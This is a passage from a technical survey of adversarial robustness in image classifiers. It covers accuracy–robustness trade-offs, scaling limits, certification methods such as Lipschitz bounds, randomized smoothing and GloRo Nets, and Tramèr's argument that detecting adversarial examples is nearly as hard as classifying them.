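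| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −29.5 points | −14.0 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −17.9 points | −8.5 points |

The comparison with the best ordinary network mixes the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training with the effects of other differences, such as network size and training data. The last column gives a better estimate of that loss, but it is still inexact. Many of the robust CIFAR networks were trained on millions of artificial images, while the published figures for ordinary networks mostly come from the standard training sets. If the extra images raise clean accuracy, adversarial training lowers it by more than the table suggests. For ImageNet, Bunzel also took the accuracies of many ordinary networks from an older training recipe, although better recipes exist.

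However, the averages include many old models. On CIFAR-10, the ten most robust models in the L∞ list have an average clean accuracy of 93.65%, six points above the average for the whole list. The best of them is about one point behind RobustBench's ordinary network, which is a smaller model. On CIFAR-100, the ten most robust models average 74.87%, so the loss of clean accuracy is still substantial when there are more classes to distinguish.

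### Whether accuracy and robustness must conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that some loss of accuracy can be unavoidable. Their example has two classes, labelled +1 and −1. One input value equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each other value is almost pure noise, but its average is slightly above zero for class +1 and slightly below zero for class −1.

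Suppose there are 10,000 of these weak values, each with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other. Averaging them reduces the standard deviation to 0.01, so the sign of the average gives the right label about 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who shifts every value by 0.06 can make the weak values of one class look like those of the other, and a classifier that uses this sign is then wrong about 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong value is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

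No classifier can have both advantages. A classifier that is right more than 95% of the time must sometimes rely on the weak values instead of the strong one, and the attacker controls the weak values completely. If a classifier's clean error is δ, its robust accuracy can be at most 19δ, where 19 is the ratio of 95% to 5%. A clean accuracy of 99% therefore limits robust accuracy to 19%. The weak values correspond to the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues blamed for adversarial examples.

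The argument is valid for this example, but photographs may be different. In the example, a small change makes evidence for one class indistinguishable from evidence for the other. If photographs of different classes are far enough apart, as the existence theorem in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* requires, one classifier can be both accurate and robust. People recognise most photographs before and after a small attack, which suggests that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is limited at the usual attack budgets.

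Between 2018 and 2024, the best networks on RobustBench improved by about 30 points in robust accuracy and 6.5 points in clean accuracy, so these results don't show a fixed trade-off between the two either. Two other entries combine an ordinary network with a robust one and reach clean accuracies of about 95.2%, with robust accuracies of 69.71% and 68.06%. Compared with the most robust network, they gain about 1.5 points of clean accuracy and lose four to six points of robust accuracy. Today's best methods still show a trade-off, but this may reflect the methods and the amount of data more than any fundamental limit on classifying photographs.

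### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether larger networks and more data would solve the problem. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images. The images came from seven generators of different quality. They then fitted the formula

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second shrinks with more data, but E remains however large both become. B and E also depend on how closely the artificial images resemble real ones. The formula accurately predicted the losses of networks trained on images from two generators that the researchers had left out when fitting it.

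According to the formula, when the artificial images are good, the network and the dataset should grow at similar rates. With ten times as much computation, the network should be about 3.6 times as large and the dataset about 2.7 times as large. Earlier work had departed from this balance. By following it, Bartoldson and colleagues matched the previous record with 20% less training computation, then set a new record with a larger computing budget.

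The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, even with perfect images and unlimited computation. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which they estimate at 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available. Their best network took more than 10²¹ operations. This is a very long extrapolation from only one family of networks, trained in one way. It gives good reason to doubt that more computation alone will be enough, but it doesn't rule out that a better design or training method could raise the limit.

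The researchers also ran a small study in which people labelled some of the AutoAttack images that had fooled their best network. They estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original labels. One picture of a horse, for instance, no longer looked like a horse to people. CIFAR-10 images are so small and blurred that changing every value by eight grey levels can alter what they seem to show. Because the test keeps the original label, a network that correctly recognised the new content would be marked wrong.

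If this estimate is right, a classifier that matched human judgment would score about 90%, so the best network falls short by about 16 points rather than 26. But the human score depends on the attack. These changes were designed to fool a robust network, and *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* found that such changes mislead people more than changes designed to fool ordinary networks do. An attacker who could compute the worst change for a person would presumably reduce the human score further.

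As of April 2026, the 2024 network was still first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, which had no entries from later years. This fits the slow progress that Bartoldson and colleagues predicted, but it may also mean that fewer researchers are submitting results.

### Attacks measured in other norms

Stability under one norm guarantees little under another. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier is stable against every L∞ change of up to 8/255, or 8 grey levels. An L2 change of 0.5 can still move a single pixel value by about 128 grey levels. The L∞ guarantee covers all L2 changes only up to a size of 8/255, or about 0.03. Conversely, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, stability against every L2 change of up to 0.5 guarantees stability against L∞ changes only up to 0.5/√3,072, which is about 0.009, or 2.3 grey levels.

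In practice, protection may carry over better than this, because an attacker doesn't always need the extreme changes that a norm permits. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, attacked standard networks with a fixed L1 budget and then also limited how much any one value could change. On ImageNet, attacks with an L1 budget of 20 fooled a standard network on 89% of the images it had labelled correctly, and on 85% when no value could change by more than four grey levels. Most of the successful attacks therefore had alternatives within the common L∞ budget of 4/255. A network that was stable under that budget would resist those alternatives, but it might still fail if the attacker changed 20 values from black to full brightness. Adversarially trained networks varied more in how much the limit weakened the attacks, so these figures may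 not apply to them.

Networks look less robust when tested against many kinds of attack. Talluri summarises MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark that tested 16 networks against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. The networks did worse than random guessing when scored only on the most damaging attack, even where their average results had improved. A network with a high L∞ score may therefore offer little protection against an attacker who can choose another kind of change.

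Training on a larger scale can improve robustness in several norms at once. The large transformer in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* also beat earlier ImageNet records by 14.2 points in L2 and 12.9 points in L1. It had both adversarial training and a very large collection of images, so its results don't show the effect of scale alone.

### Large models without adversarial training

Networks that learn from huge collections of images and text can recognise many kinds of picture without special training, but they are still not stable under attack. Fort and Lakshminarayanan designed changes to images that fooled CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and the same changes misled other large models that accept both images and text. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that the undefended CLIP classifiers they tested were also open to attack.

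CLIP dates from 2021, so these results are only indirect evidence about the multimodal models of 2025 and 2026. Bartoldson and colleagues think making such models robust may be impractical, since adversarial training takes a great deal of compute even for a dataset as simple as CIFAR-10. A ninefold increase in the compute for each training round is manageable for a small classifier, but perhaps not for a model that is already among the most compute-intensive to train.

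## What can be proved about a particular classifier

When an attack fails to change a photograph's label, a better attack may still succeed. A certificate is a proof that the classifier gives the same label to every image within a certain distance of the photograph, so no attack within that distance can change the label. This distance is called the certified radius and is measured in a stated norm. A classifier's certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that it labels correctly and that have a certificate for at least that radius.

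The true accuracy against the worst possible changes lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under the best known attack. Leino and colleagues measured both for a CIFAR-10 network with an L2 budget of 36/255. The network labelled 77.0% of unmodified images correctly and 69.2% under the PGD attack, and its certified accuracy was 58.4%, so its true accuracy at this budget is between 58.4% and 69.2%. An ordinary network labelled 31.9% correctly under PGD and had a certified accuracy of zero, so its true accuracy could be anywhere from zero to 31.9%.

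Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that a classifier can be robust without being certifiable, or the reverse. An adversarially trained network may keep the same label when most photographs are changed slightly, although nobody can prove it. A linear classifier is easy to certify, but an image may be very close to its decision boundary.

Good attacks can closely estimate an image's distance to the decision boundary. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, ran seven attacks on small networks for which they could also compute the exact distance. Together, the attacks overestimated it by only 2% to 5% on average. This is encouraging for scores that rely on attacks, but nobody can make the same comparison for large networks, and a small average error does not guarantee a small error on any particular image.

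### Three ways to certify an image

Many networks contain units that compute ReLU(z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a network that looks at two pixel values, x₁ and x₂, and labels them "flat" if they differ by less than 0.5 and "edge" if they differ by more. It has two such units,

a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and b = ReLU(x₂ − x₁),

and its score is 0.5 − a − b, which is positive for "flat" and negative for "edge". For the image (0.6, 0.4), a is 0.2, b is 0 and the score is 0.3. We want to know how large an L∞ change is certain to leave the label as "flat".

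*Exact search* works because a ReLU network consists of linear pieces. Once we fix which units are positive, the score is a linear function, and standard methods can find its lowest value within the budget. If only a is positive, the score is 0.5 − (x₁ − x₂), and an attacker can lower it to 0.3 − 2ε at most by raising x₁ by ε and lowering x₂ by ε. If only b is positive, the score can't fall below 0.7 − 2ε, and the two units are never positive together. The image is therefore stable for every ε below 0.15. For a larger ε, the search returns a countermodel, such as (0.76, 0.24) for ε = 0.16.

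Given enough time, exact search always gives the right answer, but n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Solvers can rule out many combinations at once, but *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported that no exact method had handled more than about 100,000 units, and that networks of this size had to be trained in a way that limited what they could learn.

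*Layer-by-layer bounds* are faster. They give each unit a range guaranteed to contain its value, and use the ranges in one layer to compute those in the next. With ε = 0.13, x₁ is between 0.47 and 0.73 and x₂ is between 0.27 and 0.53, so a is at most 0.46 and b is at most 0.06. The lowest score these ranges allow is 0.5 − 0.46 − 0.06 = −0.02. Because this is negative, the method can't certify the image, although the exact search shows that the image is stable. The bound is too loose because the method bounds a and b separately, ignoring that they can't both be positive. It certifies this image only for ε below 0.125, and in a deep network this looseness accumulates from layer to layer.

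A *Lipschitz bound* is a constant L such that changing the input by a distance r, anywhere in the input space, never changes the output by more than L × r. Multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives a constant for the whole network. In the example, an L∞ change of ε alters x₁ − x₂ by at most 2ε, so each unit changes by at most 2ε and the score by at most 4ε. A score of 0.3 thus guarantees stability up to 0.3/4 = 0.075, half the true distance. But the same constant applies to every image, so certifying a new one takes only one run of the network.

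### Networks that change slowly

For a classifier with many labels and an L2 budget, the Lipschitz certificate has a radius of

(top score − second score) / (√2 × L).

The factor √2 appears because an attacker can lower the top score and raise the second at the same time. If the two scores change by u and v, then √(u² + v²) is at most L × r, so the gap shrinks by at most √2 × L × r.

A large gap between the top two scores guarantees little robustness if the Lipschitz constant L is also large. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network's top score for a CIFAR-10 photograph was 10.2 above its second score, but the gap shrank to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 for the same photograph.

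One way to build such a network is to use only orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. ReLU never moves two values further apart, so every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and so does the whole network. Training must then make the gaps between scores large, or the certificates will be correct but too small to be useful.

This approach doesn't work for standard transformers because their attention layers multiply the input by itself and so have no finite Lipschitz constant. Researchers have designed substitutes for these layers, but Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

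### The complexity of attack and defence

Exact certification is slow, and better software probably can't change that. Marro and Lombardi proved that finding an adversarial example for a ReLU network is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, as it can here by running the network on the example. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. Finding an adversarial example is one of them because a ReLU network can compute any formula of propositional logic. An attack on such a network then has to find true and false values that satisfy the formula, which is the standard example of an NP-complete problem. Proving that no adversarial example exists is coNP-complete, the equivalent for proofs that there is no solution.

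Building a robust network is harder still. Compare the two questions:

- Attack: is there an image x′ within the budget of x that gets a different label?
- Defence: are there parameters θ for which every image x′ within the budget of x gets the same label as x?

There is no quick way to check whether a given set of parameters makes a classifier robust, because that requires proving that no adversarial example exists. Marro and Lombardi proved that finding such parameters is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, even for a single image. Σ₂ᴾ contains the problems that would be in NP if a computer could solve any NP problem in one step. Finding robust parameters is therefore strictly harder than finding an attack, provided that the polynomial hierarchy doesn't collapse, which is a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP.

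The theorem assumes that each image takes a fixed number of bits, as image files do. The problem also specifies which parameters are allowed, because otherwise setting all the weights to zero would give a network that is perfectly stable but useless.

The theorem's main limitation is that it describes the worst case. The networks in the proof encode logical formulas and may not resemble networks trained on photographs. Attacking is NP-complete in general, but PGD usually fools ordinary networks in seconds. Marro and Lombardi suggest that the asymmetry helps explain why attackers keep breaking new defences. That may be so, but many of those defences failed because they only masked their gradients, and the theorem isn't needed to explain that.

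The result applies to defences that are complete when training ends. Marro and Lombardi also describe a classifier that runs an exact attack on each incoming image and certifies the image if the attack finds no adversarial example within ε. Running this defence is NP-hard, while fooling it with a larger change is Σ₂ᴾ-hard, so the attacker now has the harder problem. But solving an NP-hard problem for every image is impractical for a large network.

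### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing needs no analysis of the network. It makes many copies of an image and adds random noise, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, to every value in each copy. A base classifier labels the copies, and the method outputs the most common label. This procedure defines a new "smoothed" classifier, and the certificate applies to it, not to the base classifier.

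Let p_A be the share of noisy copies that get the most common label, A, and p_B the share that get the runner-up, B. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier still answers A after any change with an L2 norm below

R = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and an attacker who moves the image by a distance r moves the whole cloud with it. We know only that label A covers a share p_A of the original cloud. How small could its share of the shifted cloud be? The shifted cloud is denser than the original ahead of the image, in the direction of the move, and thinner behind it. A loses most if its region lies as far back as possible, which means that it ends at a flat surface perpendicular to the move. For a share p_A of the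 original cloud to lie behind this surface, the surface must be σΦ⁻¹(p_A) ahead of the image. After the move it is only σΦ⁻¹(p_A) − r ahead, so A's share is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ).

By the same argument, B's share is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). A is certain to win as long as

Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ > Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ,

and solving this for r gives R.

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16. With a closer vote of 0.9 to 0.1, the radius falls to 0.64. Nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone, because a base classifier with the flat boundary used in the proof would change its answer just beyond R.

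For a 224 × 224 colour image and σ = 0.5, the noise has an L2 norm of about 194, more than 150 times the certified radius of 1.16. An ordinary network does badly on such noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy photographs. Newer methods first clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates pictures by removing noise. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses one with 552 million parameters for ImageNet. More noise allows larger certified radii but makes images harder to recognise, so using a single σ for every image forces a compromise. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* therefore varies the noise level from image to image, and reports good results at both small and large radii.

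Cleaning the noisy image with a diffusion model introduces errors. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier on the cases where the diffusion model misjudges the noise. On handwritten digits, this gave a certified accuracy of 92.0% at a radius of 1.25, compared with 89.8% for the best earlier method.

### The cost of sampling

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it from a sample of noisy copies. To be safe, it uses a value that p_A is very likely to exceed and assumes all the other votes went to B. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies and allowed a 0.1% chance of a false certificate for each image. On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, that permits up to ten false certificates on average.

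If 99% of 100,000 copies get label A, allowing for sampling error lowers the radius of 1.16 by less than 2%. With 1,000 copies, it lowers the safe value of p_A to about 97.6% and the radius to 0.99. The number of copies also limits the radius the program can certify, which is at most about 3.8σ (1.9 for σ = 0.5) even if all 100,000 copies get the same label.

Certifying one ImageNet photograph with randomized smoothing took 110 seconds. When Leino and colleagues compared methods on CIFAR-10, smoothing took more than ten hours to certify the whole test set, while their Lipschitz method took less than half a second.

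Predicting a label without a certificate takes much less computation, because the program can use 100 copies and abstain if the vote is close. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make abstentions much more common, even within the certified radius, by pushing an image to where the vote is nearly tied. Within that radius, A would still win a vote over all possible noise, but a small sample may not show this clearly enough.

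### Why large L∞ radii are hard to reach

An L∞ change of ε can have an L2 norm of ε√d, so an L2 radius of R guarantees stability only up to R/√d in L∞. Cohen and colleagues also proved that, if we know only the vote shares, every change with an L2 norm greater than R would change the smoothed prediction for some base classifier with those shares. So Gaussian smoothing can't guarantee an L∞ radius larger than R/√d without more information about the network.

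For R = 1.16, the guarantee covers about 5.3 grey levels on CIFAR-10 images, where √d is 55, but less than one on 224 × 224 images, where √d is 388. The usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 would require an L2 radius of about 6.1. With 100,000 copies and a unanimous vote, certifying that radius would require a σ of at least 1.6, which is more than the full range from black to white.

Larger images can tolerate more noise, because neighbouring pixels carry similar information and averaging them removes some of the noise. If σ could grow in proportion to the width of the image, R/√d would stay the same. But averaging also removes fine detail, which a classifier may need to tell similar classes apart.

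### A guarantee for every possible image

Each certificate so far applies to a single image. The globally robust networks (GloRo Nets) of Leino and colleagues use the Lipschitz certificate as a rule for rejecting images, which gives a guarantee over the whole input space.

Suppose that changing an image by a distance r changes the network's score for label i by at most Kᵢ × r. The GloRo Net accepts the top label, j, only if its score exceeds that of every other label i by more than

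(Kᵢ + Kⱼ) × ε.

Otherwise it rejects the image by returning ⊥. If both constants are 10 and ε is 0.1, the required gap between the scores is 2. It therefore accepts "cat" when "cat" scores 7 and "dog" scores 4, but rejects the image when the scores are 7 and 5.5.

If the GloRo Net accepts "cat" at an image x, the underlying network also labels every image within ε of x "cat". A change of length ε lowers the "cat" score by at most K_cat × ε and raises the "dog" score by at most K_dog × ε. The GloRo Net accepts "cat" only if the "cat" score at x exceeds the "dog" score by more than the sum of these two amounts, so "cat" still has the higher score after the change. The same is true for every other label in place of "dog".

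It follows that accepted images with different labels are always more than 2ε apart. Suppose instead that the GloRo Net accepts x₁ as "cat" and x₂ as "dog" and that they are at most 2ε apart. The point halfway between them is then within ε of both. The underlying network must label this point "cat", because it is close to x₁, and "dog", because it is close to x₂. It can give only one label, so no such pair exists. (The halfway point may fall between two grey levels, but the proof still works, because the Lipschitz bound covers those points too.)

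An attacker who starts from an image the classifier accepts as a cat must change it by more than 2ε to get any other label accepted, though a smaller change may be enough to make the classifier refuse. This holds whether the starting image is a photograph, static or anything else.

### Wrong labels and frequent refusals

The proof doesn't show that the labels are correct. If the names "cat" and "dog" were swapped in a GloRo Net, the scores, constants and accepted regions would not change, so the guarantee would still hold even though the network would label cats as dogs. More generally, if a network is confidently wrong about an image, a certificate guarantees that it gives the same wrong label to every nearby image.

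The proof also doesn't limit how often the network rejects, since a network that rejects every image meets the definition. A large ε forces many rejections. Dai and Gifford's L2 limit implies that if ε is 3.26 or more, and the underlying network assigns a class to at most half of the input space, the rule must reject over 99% of the points in that class.

The CIFAR-10 network of Leino and colleagues labelled 77.0% of test photographs correctly, but only 58.4% were both correctly labelled and certified. Because a GloRo Net rejects any image it cannot certify, it must reject the other 18.6%, which it would otherwise have labelled correctly. It may also reject some or all of the 23.0% it mislabels, so the published accuracies imply a total refusal rate between 18.6% and 41.6%.

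Some of these refusals come from an imprecise Lipschitz bound. The computed constant for this network was 15.8, while the steepest change Leino and colleagues could find corresponded to 11.0. They estimate that using the lower figure would have raised certified accuracy from 58% to 64%, but the lower figure isn't proven to be safe.

A global bound need not cause refusals on a given set of images. Leino and colleagues proved that if local bounds can certify every image in a finite set, some classifier gives those images the same labels and can certify them all with a single global bound. Their construction draws a boundary midway between differently labelled images and scores each image by its distance from that boundary. The proof shows only that such a classifier exists, and training may not produce it. A boundary drawn around known images may also be in the wrong place for new ones.

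### Mistakes in the certifying program

The proof behind a certificate assumes exact arithmetic, but the program that issues the certificate has to round numbers. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler and colleagues, who built a formally verified certifier and found exploitable flaws in the original GloRo program. In one demonstration, GloRo certified 98.42% of handwritten test digits at an L2 radius of 1.58, although attacks produced adversarial examples within that distance.

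The method for computing the Lipschitz constant L can also cause errors. To estimate how much a layer can stretch its input, many programs use a procedure that approaches the true value from below. If the program stops the procedure too early, L comes out too small and the certified radius too large. Other procedures approach the true value from above, so stopping early only makes the certified radius smaller than it could be.

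### Certified accuracies in 2025 and 2026

The highest accuracies with non-random certificates in the table are from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). LipNeXt is a family of networks with orthogonal weights and a Lipschitz constant of 1, and the largest has about two billion parameters. The table compares it with BRONet (Lai et al., 2025) and two older results. All radii are in the L2 norm.

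| Dataset | Classifier | L2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | GloRo Net, 2021 | 36/255 | 77.0% | 58.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet, 2025 | 36/255 | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 2026 | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | The same LipNeXt network | 72/255 | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | The same LipNeXt network | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | BRONet, 2025 | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
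| ImageNet | LipNeXt, 2026 | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt trained for a larger radius, 2026 | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | Randomized smoothing, 2019 | 1 | 57% | 37% |

A radius of 36/255 lets an attacker change one value by 36 grey levels, or 1,296 values by one level each. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is now only 11 points below clean accuracy at this radius, but 37 points below at three times the radius (about 0.42). The 20 networks in Bunzel's survey averaged 76% accuracy under attack at a slightly larger radius, 0.5. Accuracy under attack may overstate those networks' robustness, but the certified networks are also limited by the restrictions on computation that their guarantees require.

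Adding artificial training images raised the certified accuracy of a LipNeXt network with 256 million parameters on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 79.2% at a radius of 36/255, and from 43.3% to 54.9% at 108/255. Making the layers four times as wide also raised certified accuracy, from 22.9% to 30.0% in tests on 400 ImageNet classes at a radius of 1, but adding layers beyond 64 made no difference. On the full ImageNet at 36/255, LipNeXt is only half a percentage point ahead of BRONet, although only BRONet used artificial images there.

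Brau and colleagues note a possible weakness in the LipNeXt figures. Hu and colleagues train in low-precision arithmetic to save time, so rounding, both in training and in the final certificate, can affect whether the Lipschitz constant is actually 1.

At a radius of 1 on ImageNet, the 2019 smoothing result is still about 15 percentage points ahead of LipNeXt. The smoothing certificates have a small chance of error, and Cohen and colleagues tested only 500 images, but neither explains so large a gap. Smoothing has probably improved since then, because it can use any base classifier, and *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) starts from one with a clean accuracy of 88.6%.

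None of these L2 certificates comes close to covering the usual L∞ budgets. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 108/255 guarantees that the prediction stays the same when every value changes by up to 1.9 grey levels, while the standard attack test allows changes of up to eight. On a 224 × 224 image, a radius of 1 doesn't cover a change of one grey level to every value. Leino and colleagues found their method for bounding the Lipschitz constant too loose in L∞, and point to methods designed for that norm, such as layer-by-layer bounds.

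## Whether a classifier can reliably reject perturbed images

Leino and colleagues' GloRo Net rejects every image it cannot certify, including many ordinary photographs. Many other methods, called detectors, do not certify images and try to reject only those that someone has altered. A detector may be a separate program that inspects each image or a rule inside the classifier. Either way, the whole system returns a label or ⊥.

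### Counting errors when a classifier may refuse

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, counts errors as follows. Let x be a photograph with true label y, and let ε be the attacker's budget. A classifier f is robust with rejection at x if

- f(x) = y, and
- f(x′) is either y or ⊥ for every image x′ within ε of x.

The robust error with rejection is the share of photographs that fail at least one of these conditions. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 photographs correctly, rejects 6 and mislabels 4. If an attacker can alter 30 of the 90 so that the classifier mislabels them instead of rejecting them, the robust error with rejection is 40%. The 6 rejections count as errors because those photographs were unaltered, so a classifier can't get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

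Rejecting altered images looks easier than labelling them all correctly. *Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) gives the example of a medical program that requests further tests when it detects a possible attack. The program only has to detect that its diagnosis is unreliable, not find the right one. The attacker's task is also harder, because the altered image must both get a wrong label and avoid rejection.

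Tramèr compares two invented claims about CIFAR-10. The first is that a classifier achieves 90% robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 4/255, and the second is that a detector achieves 90% robust accuracy with rejection at 8/255. The best classifier known at the time, trained without extra data, reached about 79% at 4/255, so experts would immediately doubt the first claim. They would find the second harder to judge, even though Tramèr proved that the two claims are equivalent apart from computing time.

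### Turning a detector into a classifier

The proof builds a classifier that never rejects out of any detector. Given an image z, the new classifier works in three steps:

1. Run the detector on z. If it returns a label, return that label.
2. If it returns ⊥, search the images within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that image.
3. If the search finds nothing, return a random label.

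Suppose the detector is robust with rejection at a photograph x of a cat, and an attacker changes x by at most ε/2 to produce z. If the detector accepts z, it must label z "cat", because z is within ε of x.

If the detector rejects z, the search will find an accepted image, because x is within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts x. The search may find a different accepted image, z′, first. But z′ is at most ε/2 from z, and z is at most ε/2 from x, so z′ is at most ε from x. The detector must label any accepted image that close to x "cat", so the new classifier returns "cat".

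The new classifier is therefore robust at ε/2 wherever the detector is robust with rejection at ε, so its robust error at ε/2 is no higher than the detector's at ε. It is also at least as accurate on unmodified photographs, because it assigns the same label whenever the detector assigns one.

Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits either 00000 or 11111. The receiver can detect up to four flipped digits but can correct at most two, by choosing the nearer valid message. Detection also reaches twice as far as correction in this case.

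The proof uses only the fact that going from x to z′ by way of z can't be shorter than going directly, so it works for all four norms. It doesn't cover stickers and other adversarial patches, whose size is usually measured by the area they cover. Two small patches in opposite corners add up to a change that no single small patch could make, so patch size doesn't meet this condition.

### Why the new classifier is impractical

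If ε is eight grey levels, the search covers every image within four levels of z. Each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image then has up to nine possible settings, so there are about 10^2931 images to search. A program could use PGD to look for an accepted image instead, but the guarantee would fail whenever PGD failed to find one that existed. The construction shows that a robust classifier exists and specifies how it works, but it requires too much computation to run on images of this size.

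A robust classifier can also be turned into a detector that rejects an image z if the classifier gives any image within ε/2 of z a different label, and otherwise returns the classifier's label for z. If the classifier is robust at ε/2, this detector is robust with rejection at ε, by the same halfway-point argument that applies to GloRo Nets. But the detector also rejects unmodified photographs that lie within ε/2 of a decision boundary, so its clean accuracy can be as low as the classifier's robust accuracy.

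Results from certified systems closely fit this factor of two. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier had a robust accuracy of 39% at a perturbation budget of 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. At double the budgets, the figures were 33% for the classifier at 8/255 and 32% for the detector at 16/255.

Few researchers would be surprised that a robust classifier can exist, since people already recognise slightly altered photographs. Tramèr's argument relies on the stronger claim that a classifier built from a detector needs no training images beyond those the detector used. If a lack of data limits robust classifiers, unlimited computing time won't help, and a detector that implies a classifier more robust than any known is as surprising as the classifier itself.

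Tramèr offers two pieces of evidence that data is the limit. First, Schmidt and colleagues showed that robust classification needs more examples, however much computation is available. Second, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, so the difficulty lies in new images. Bartoldson and colleagues have since raised robust accuracy by using more computation together with more data. But they used the computation for training, while Tramèr's construction uses it to search around each new image. It is not yet known whether such a search could make classifiers much more robust.

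The reduction also implies that if no classifier can exceed some robust accuracy at a given budget, no detector can exceed it at twice that budget. (Tramèr writes half the budget, but his theorem gives twice.) In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, a reject option doesn't help even at the original budget. The attacker can make inputs from one class look exactly like unaltered inputs from the other, so a detector that rejected the altered inputs would also reject the unaltered ones.

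Computational limits on robust classification, such as the one Bubeck and colleagues found, don't carry over to detection. An efficient detector for their tasks would imply only an inefficient robust classifier, which their result doesn't rule out.

### Checking published claims

Tramèr used the reduction to check 14 published detectors. For each one, he compared the robust accuracy claimed at ε, with rejection allowed, to the best known robust accuracy of a classifier at ε/2. For 12 of them, the claim implied a classifier more robust than any then known, although none of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough.

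Most papers on detectors don't report robust error with rejection, so Tramèr calculated an upper limit for it:

robust error with rejection ≤ clean error + false alarms + missed attacks.

One CIFAR-10 detector had a clean error of 5%, rejected up to 20% of unmodified images and missed up to 19% of attacks within an L2 budget of 4.0. These failures add up to at most 44%, or less if some images fail in more than one way, so the paper's claim amounts to a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The best known classifier had a robust accuracy of only 10%, even at the smaller L2 budget of 2.0.

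The same detector's result on handwritten digits was even less plausible. The budget there was 8.9, much more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of a different class. An attacker with this budget could usually replace a 3 with a genuine 8, which a detector would have no reason to reject.

A claim that fails this check may still be true, but it would then imply a major discovery that went unnoticed, so weak testing is a more likely explanation. Most of the 14 papers measured how often their detector caught a fixed set of attacks that weren't designed to evade it, and later tests with adaptive attacks broke many of these detectors. Passing the check is little evidence that a detector is robust, since one with a modest claim may pass and still fail against a better attack.

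The same check works with newer figures. A claim that a detector exceeds 73.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 is implicitly a claim to beat the best RobustBench classifier at 8/255.

### An attacker who cannot choose the direction

Rejection makes a much bigger difference when the attacker is restricted in a different way. In *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020) study an attacker who changes an image's features, which are the numbers in the network's last layer before the scores. A tiny change to an image can move its features a long way, so the paper lets the attacker move them any distance, but only in a random direction.

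They proved that a classifier that never abstains must do badly against this attacker. For nearly every image in at least one class, a random direction leads to a wrong label with probability close to one half. If the boundary between two classes is flat, for example, about half of all directions lead towards it, and the attacker can go as far as necessary to cross it. Bending the boundary around one class protects that class but leaves the other more exposed.

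The proof for boundaries of any shape uses a very large ball around all the ordinary features. Every point in the ball has some label, so at least one class fills no more than half of it. Call this class "cat". Because the ball is so large, centring it on a particular cat image hardly changes which points it contains. A random point in the moved ball therefore has at least about a 50% chance of having another label, and the direction from the cat image to that point is random.

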